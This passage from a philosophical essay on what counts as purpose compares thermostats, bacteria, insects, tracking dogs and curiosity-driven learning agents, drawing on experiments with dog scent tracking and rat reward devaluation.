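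Learning progress itself also seems to guide what people explore. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) saw a similar preference in 102 four-year-olds, who guessed where characters in a touchscreen game were hiding and could switch between characters freely (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*).

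It is less clear exactly what such learners track. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that the usual formula may be a poor guide and that researchers need new experiments to distinguish the possible interpretations. They would count any change in performance, up or down, as progress. Suppose the monsters suddenly change their tastes, and a player who was right nine times in ten is now right six times in ten. Her progress is negative on the usual formula, so she should leave just when there is something new to learn, whereas on theirs the change is a reason to stay.

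Learning progress comes closer than raw surprise or information gain to giving a system goals that nobody specified, because the learner takes up tasks in an order that suits its abilities, without a designer having to list them. But Clark argues that circumstances can subvert any goal stated purely in terms of information. A learner that seeks progress could spend its life in front of a screen that offers one simple puzzle after another, improving a little with each. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a similar case, in which an agent gets no reward for watching a screen flip between a few pictures but could still watch forever if the screen kept showing new ones.

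Whether this is a trap depends on which purpose we consider. If the learner's only end is to make progress, the puzzles serve it perfectly. People call the learner trapped because they wanted it to do something else, or because they would want something else if they were the learner. The ranking argument therefore only half applies to learning progress. A system that seeks progress can acquire new ends, such as mastering the third family of monsters, but it must already value progress, and the origin of that value still needs explaining.

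### Where the value of learning comes from

A cyberneticist would look for a set point, and research on infants offers a candidate. Clark reports that Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed 7- and 8-month-old babies sequences of events and measured each event's complexity by its surprisal. The babies were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high. Kidd and colleagues concluded that infants try to keep taking in information at a medium rate. That rate would be the set point, and deviations in either direction would be errors, as with a thermostat.

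The comparison has limits. A preference for medium complexity is not enough to show a preference for learning, since a fair coin keeps delivering a steady, medium amount of surprisal after there is nothing left to learn about it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* recounts the psychologist George Loewenstein's theory that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Closing that gap looks like correcting an error, as a heater does when it warms a room to a set temperature. But *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* points out that partial knowledge can expose new questions, so an answer may widen the gap before further answers narrow it. A cyberneticist can allow for this by including what the person wants to know in the reference and letting the reference change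 as the person learns. The feedback loop then does not explain why the person wants to know it.

On the teleosemantic view, the function of curiosity is whatever effect led selection or learning to preserve it. Clark thinks that infants' attraction to slightly novel events is a good candidate for an innate tendency, because it would lead them to the experiences from which they can learn most. If he is right, a baby absorbed in a screen of endless puzzles resembles the frog that snaps at a pellet, because each responds as its ancestors did but without the benefit that preserved the response. By this standard, whether the screen is a "trap" does not depend on what onlookers want. Burda's agents have no such ancestry. Training strengthened whatever behaviour raised their surprisal, so raising surprisal is the best candidate for the behaviour's function, and an agent in front of the random screen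 is performing that function.

On the dynamical view, it matters what would happen to the system if it failed to learn. Berseth and colleagues describe their agents as reaching "homeostasis". These agents avoid losing at Tetris because losing is unfamiliar, but a loss does not damage the agent's program, and another game begins. Burda and colleagues say more bluntly that dying is just another change of state for their agents, which avoid it only when it leads somewhere dull, such as the too-familiar start of the game. Neither kind of agent depends on staying alive to keep its own parts working, but a foraging rat does. If the rat never explores, it may have nowhere to go when its usual food runs out, and if it explores carelessly, a cat may catch it, so exploring can go well or badly for the rat itself. The reader of poetry is harder to classify, because nothing in her body would break down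 if she closed the book.

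## Where purpose begins between the thermostat and the hunting dog

It is hard to say whether Burda's curious agents or a bacterium comes closer to having a purpose. The agents explore but have nothing to lose, while a bacterium can starve but may never act just to find something out. The table separates six capacities that the five views treat, in different combinations, as signs of purpose.

| | Cup of tea | Thermostat | Bacterium | Insects | Tracking dog |
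|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches one end by several means | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acts to gain information | No | No | No clear case | Possibly | Probably |
| Pursues something absent | No | No | No | Yes, in some species | Yes |
| Drops an aim when its result loses value | No | No | In some species | Unclear | Probably, unless tracking has become a habit |
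| Has something at stake | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The hard entries

Reaching an end by several means requires a change of method, not just a different starting point. A bacterium can reach food from many places, but always by running and tumbling. A dog can either follow scent on the ground or, as the review *Canine Olfaction* notes, raise its nose and search for scent in the air. Benediktová, Adámková and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetic alignment enhances homing efficiency of hunting dogs*, fitted 27 hunting dogs with GPS collars and let them chase game in Czech forests while their owners stayed hidden. The dogs retraced their own tracks on 399 returns and took a new route on 223. The wind rarely blew from the owner towards a dog that took a new route, so smell cannot explain most of these returns.

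Acting to gain information is harder to establish. A bacterium has to swim to detect a change in concentration, so its movements bring it information, but there is no good evidence that it chooses a movement because of what it would learn. A moth that loses a scent sweeps from side to side. Infotaxis would produce similar sweeps, but so would a fixed rule such as "when the scent stops, fly across the wind".

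The Czech dogs are a better candidate. Those that took a new route mostly began with a run of about 20 metres along the north–south axis, regardless of where their owner was. Dogs that did this took more direct routes home than dogs whose first run was east–west. Benediktová and colleagues suggest that the run helps a dog line up its mental map with a magnetic compass. If they are right, the dog makes a detour to find out where it is. But the GPS tracks show only the direction of the run, so they can't establish what the dog gets from it.

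To pursue something absent, a system must keep heading for it without any present sign of it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room doesn't do this, because it only reacts to its current reading. Desert ants do more. After wandering in search of food, an ant walks straight back to its nest, and if a researcher carries it elsewhere first, it walks to where the nest would have been and searches there.

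The bacterium is the simplest clear case of a system with something at stake. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that it swims towards compounds it can use and away from substances that interfere with its metabolism. But an organism can have something at stake even if its survival doesn't depend on everything it does. A well-fed dog may follow a trail for a chance to play with a stick, and its body will keep working whether or not it gets the stick.

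### Two rankings of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a bloodhound following a trail was not predicting anything. They argued that prediction requires information about time and about at least one direction in space. They believed that smell indicates only distance, through its intensity, whereas hearing and especially sight locate things more precisely and so allow better prediction. They also thought that good senses were not enough, because a machine that anticipates the path of a moving light needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret the signal.

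Friston and colleagues rank behaviour differently. They draw a "bright line" between actions based on a model that includes the consequences of acting and those based on a model without them. They put thermostats below the line, as reactive, and suggest that insects might be "sentient" and mammals intentional. These placements are illustrations, and none of the paper's simulations tests an insect.

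The 1943 ranking depends on whether an animal anticipates its target's movements, while the 2023 ranking depends on whether it anticipates the results of its own movements. An animal can do either without the other. Suppose a mouse is 4 metres due north of a cat and runs east at 3 metres a second, and the cat runs at 5. If the cat always runs straight at the mouse, it catches the mouse after 1.25 seconds. If it keeps the mouse due north as it runs, it moves east at 3 metres a second and north at 4, and catches the mouse after 1 second.

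The faster method takes the cat directly to the mouse's future position, so Rosenblueth and colleagues would call it predictive. But the cat only has to correct any drift it currently sees in the mouse's direction. On the 2023 ranking, a cat that did only this would be reactive. A dog that chose where to sniff next based on what it expected to learn there would be "sentient", even if it never anticipated where its prey was going.

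### What a few footprints tell a dog

Thesen, Steen and Døving (1993), in *Behaviour of Dogs During Olfactory Tracking*, filmed four German shepherds on an airfield near Oslo to see how they worked out which way a person had walked, which the dogs were already known to be able to do. A person walked across a painted grid at about one step a second, out of sight of the dog and its handler. The dog arrived 3 minutes later on concrete, or 20 minutes later on grass, and approached the middle of the track at a right angle, so it had to choose between left and right. In all 20 tests, the dog ended up following the track in the direction the person had walked. Guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

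The dogs searched quickly until they found the track, then halted for a moment. On concrete, they slowed from about three steps a second to two, and took about 36 sniffs between breaths instead of 14. They chose a direction after sniffing two to five footprints, usually within 3 to 5 seconds, and sped up again. Slowing down delayed them, and they did it just when they had found a track but did not yet know which way it led. This fits the idea that they were acting to gain information, though it would also fit a fixed rule to slow down on meeting a fresh track.

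Hepper and Wells (2005), in *How many footsteps do dogs need to determine the direction of an odour trail?*, looked for the clue that dogs use. A person left a trail of 21 footprints, each on its own square of carpet. Six dogs brought to the middle of the trail chose the right direction more often than chance. They failed to do so when the researchers shuffled the squares, or removed the person's smell and left only the disturbance to the ground. Five footprints in the right order were enough, but three were not. The dogs in Oslo sniffed about three on average, so the number needed probably varies with the dog and the ground.

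The most likely explanation is that footprints lose scent as they age, so a fresher print smells slightly stronger. The differences must be tiny. If a print lost half its scent every 20 minutes, two prints made one second apart would differ by about 0.06 per cent, and the first and last of five by about 0.23 per cent. Hepper and Wells calculated that the smell changes enough in one or two seconds for a dog to use the difference.

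These results undermine the reason Rosenblueth and colleagues gave, because they show that a trail carries information about time and that dogs can use it. But the dogs might not have been predicting anything. They could have turned towards the stronger scent, much as a bacterium turns towards sugar. A steadily curving trail with a gap in it would be a better test. A dog that anticipated the path would cross the gap to where the curve resumed, while a dog that only followed scent would search around the place where it stopped.

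The Victorian biologist George Romanes described an occasion when his terrier may have both predicted his path and followed his trail. On a crowded bank holiday in Regent's Park, he waited until another dog distracted the terrier, then zigzagged across the broad walk and stood on a seat. When the terrier found that he had not continued in his original direction, it returned to where it had last seen him, picked up his scent and followed every zigzag. This is a single anecdote, interpreted by the dog's owner. If Romanes was right, the terrier first looked where it expected him to be, then tracked his scent when that failed. Its behaviour would then fall into two of the 1943 classes within a few minutes, which is possible because the classes sort behaviour rather than animals.

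### Whom the dog is following

A dog can follow a trail without looking for the person who made it. Bräuer and Blasi (2021), in *Dogs display owner-specific expectations based on olfaction*, tested this with 54 dogs and two people whom each dog knew well, usually its owners. The dog could follow one person's trail to a room where it found either that person or the other one. Each dog was due to face both situations, at least a week apart. The dogs were more active when the person did not match the trail, which suggests that they had expected a particular person. However, in those trials the person who made the trail had left by another door, so some of the dogs may still have been following that trail.

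Bräuer and Blasi also discuss an earlier experiment in which dogs that followed one toy's scent and found a different toy kept searching, but only on the first trial. The dogs may have learned that any toy would earn them a game, and they may also have still been able to smell toys from earlier trials.

Volmary (2026), in *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, reports a much less favourable result for 70 dogs trained to follow a particular person from a scent sample. Four people walked away from a junction, each in a different direction. The dog then smelled a sock that belonged to one of them or to someone who had not been there. Neither the handler nor anyone else with the dog knew the right answer. The dogs were correct in 18 per cent of 94 trials, against 20 per cent expected by chance. When only one person had left the junction, the dogs set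 off in the right direction in 28 per cent of tests, against 25 per cent expected by chance. Three of the 20 most promising teams succeeded when retested, and none of five teams succeeded in a further retest.

These dogs had to find the right trail, whereas the dogs in Oslo had already reached a trail and had to find its direction, so the results do not contradict each other. But they do conflict with *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, a review published in January 2026, which concludes that trained dogs can reliably follow a specific individual. The review relies partly on a 2018 field study whose methods other researchers have criticised. Volmary thinks that designs like those in the more successful studies let dogs use other cues, including unintended ones from their handlers. Some of the 70 dogs followed routes that the researchers had planned but nobody had walked.

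Several of the dogs that chose the wrong trail then kept to it for a long way. The blind test suggests that it would be more accurate to say they were trying to follow a trail than to find the missing person, though a handler watching them might well have said they were looking for the person.

### When a reward turns bad

Part of what the dogs in Oslo did looks like habit. They sometimes turned the wrong way on reaching the track, then abruptly reversed, guided by the scent. Among dogs that had already done a test that day, eight of nine first turns were in the direction rewarded the time before.

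Psychologists who study learning use "goal-directed" more strictly than Nagel did. They call an action goal-directed only if it depends on what result the animal expects and how much the animal currently wants that result. A habit is a response to the situation, as when someone heads for the office on a day off.

Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) describes two experiments that used this difference. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one food and received another food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then used an injection to make the rats ill, some after eating the earned food and others after eating the free food. When the rats next had access to the lever, it delivered nothing. Those that had been ill after eating the earned food pressed less than the others.

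The design depends on the lever producing no food during the test. If it had produced food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Instead, they must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought this food, and that this food was now bad.

Adams later found that the effect depended on the amount of training. Making the food unpleasant after about 100 rewarded presses reduced pressing, but doing so after about 500 made little difference, and the rats kept working for food they would no longer eat. Habits also form more easily when pressing faster does not bring food much faster, perhaps because the animal then has less experience of how its pressing affects the result.

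This design can also help place an animal on the ranking that Friston and colleagues propose. Suppose that a reactive program stores a learned value of 1 for pressing. That value falls only when presses go unrewarded, so illness after a meal does not change it. If each unrewarded press removes a tenth, the value drops to 0.9 and then 0.81. A planner instead multiplies the chance that pressing brings food, say 0.9, by the food's current value. If illness changes the food's value from 1 to −1, pressing is worth −0.9 the next time the planner considers it. By this test, a rat's pressing may depend on planning after 100 presses and be reactive after 500.

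There is less evidence for the other systems. A thermostat keeps heating a house after everyone has moved out. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but which it cannot use, though some other bacteria are attracted to a food only while they can digest it. Fruit flies that have learned to associate a smell with sugar tend to ignore the smell when they are full. A general loss of appetite could explain this, so the behaviour does not show that a fly connects approaching the smell with a particular result.

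An experimenter could adapt the rats' test to a tracking dog by rewarding one kind of trail with sausage and another with a ball. The dog would then eat sausage until it lost interest, and would choose between the two trails with no reward at the end of either. If it still chose the sausage trail as often as before, its tracking would be a habit in the psychologists' sense, however skilfully it followed the scent.

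### One scale, several scales or a threshold

If the six capacities formed a single scale, any system with a later capacity would also have all the earlier ones. Only seven of the 64 possible combinations would then occur, from none of the capacities to all six. The columns of the table come fairly close to this pattern if having something at stake is placed second, after correcting error.

The pattern breaks down when more artificial systems are included. A simulated searcher that uses infotaxis acts to gain information but has nothing at stake. A bacterium has something at stake but shows no clear sign of acting to gain information, so the two cannot be ranked on a single scale. Living things fit the pattern better because evolution could add planning and information-seeking only to organisms that already had to keep themselves alive, whereas engineers can build a planner that doesn't have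 to survive.

One could still give each capacity a weight and rank systems by their totals. A self-driving car corrects errors, can change its route and heads for a destination it cannot yet sense. If each capacity counts for 1 point, the car scores 3, and a bacterium that corrects errors and has something at stake scores 2. If having something at stake counts for 3 points instead, the bacterium scores 4 and the car still scores 3. The ranking therefore cannot settle which of them is closer to having a purpose, because it depends on the weights someone chooses.

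The capacities are also not completely independent. An animal can stop doing something because the result has lost its value only if its behaviour already depended on that result. Several capacities come in degrees. For example, a dog may find a trail's direction from five footprints but not from three. The capacities are probably best described as several scales, some of which depend on others.

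Rosenblueth and colleagues would have had little reason to object. They wrote that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature "arbitrarily" and leaves "an amorphous remainder". They added that one could classify behaviour by many other features, such as whether it is continuous or how many independent ways it can vary.

A scale can also have a threshold, as when water cools gradually and then freezes. The "bright line" that Friston and colleagues draw is one possible threshold. The definition is sharp, because a model either includes the consequences of acting or leaves them out. But an animal's model might cover only some actions, look only a second ahead or often be wrong. A rat that pressed the lever a third less often after the food turned bad would be hard to place on either side of the line.

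Self-production looks like a cleaner threshold, because a bacterium makes nearly all its own parts, a thermostat makes none, and few familiar things fall in between. But the first cells presumably developed from chemical systems that made only some of their own parts. If those systems had survived, the change from one to the other might look more gradual, though that would not show that a thermostat and a bacterium are alike.

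Corcoran and colleagues face a similar problem with the word "cognition". In 1996 Godfrey-Smith proposed that cognition evolved to help organisms deal with complex surroundings. On a generous reading, bacteria have cognition because they adjust their behaviour to changing conditions. Corcoran and colleagues object that this reading obscures important differences in how organisms adjust, so they define cognition more narrowly. Someone who prefers the generous reading could still accept their whole account of how bacteria work.

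### Where the five views draw the line

On the cybernetic view, the thermostat has a purpose but the tea does not, and the dog is a more elaborate system of the same general kind as the thermostat. Powers would exclude the thermostat if the purpose has to be the system's own.

If the active inference view makes planning necessary for purpose, the thermostat has no purposes, and the bacterium probably has none either. A dog that compares possible routes would have them, but experiments have yet to settle whether insects would. A heavily trained rat's lever-pressing would not be purposeful, though some of the rat's other behaviour could be.

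Teleosemantics distinguishes the bacterium from the thermostat by its history of selection, and the self-maintenance version of the dynamical view does so because the bacterium has to keep itself in existence. The simplest dynamical view equates goals with attractors, so on that view even the tea has a goal. The heavily trained rat shows that selection and self-maintenance are not equivalent criteria. Its pressing still has the function of getting food, because getting food in the past preserved the habit, but it does nothing to keep the rat alive if the rat will not eat the food.

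On the interpretive view, there is no fixed line between systems that have purposes and systems that don't, though by its test of useful prediction the tea fails, the thermostat is borderline and the dog passes. The view matches the psychologists' conclusion about the rat. "It wants the food" predicts that the rat will stop pressing once the food has made it ill. This is roughly right for a rat that has pressed the lever 100 times, but after 500 presses "it presses when it sees the lever" is shorter and more accurate.

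To find out which of these disagreements concern facts, the two sides can stop using the word "purpose" and see whether they still disagree, a test the philosopher David Chalmers recommends for disputes that may be verbal. A cyberneticist and a defender of self-maintenance could agree on all the facts about a thermostat, including that it corrects errors, that a household chose its setting and that it makes none of its own parts. Further measurement would not settle their dispute, because they disagree about which of these facts the word "purpose" should track.

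A disagreement about insects would remain. Whether a moth chooses its next movement by what it might learn is a factual question, and an experimenter could test it by offering the moth a choice between a place where scent is likely and a place where the presence or absence of scent would be more informative. Whether a police dog is following a particular person and whether any bacterium seeks information to plan its movements are also factual questions. Volmary's trials show that handlers can be wrong about the dog.

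The dispute about the rat is partly about facts and partly about words. Psychologists discovered by experiment that the rat keeps pressing after its food is spoiled. Even when everyone accepts that result, a teleosemanticist can still say that the rat presses to get food, and a psychologist can still deny it, because the teleosemanticist is explaining how the rat came to press and the psychologist is describing what would make it stop. An experimenter who wanted to end the pressing would need the psychologist's distinction, since spoiling the food works after 100 presses but largely fails after 500.
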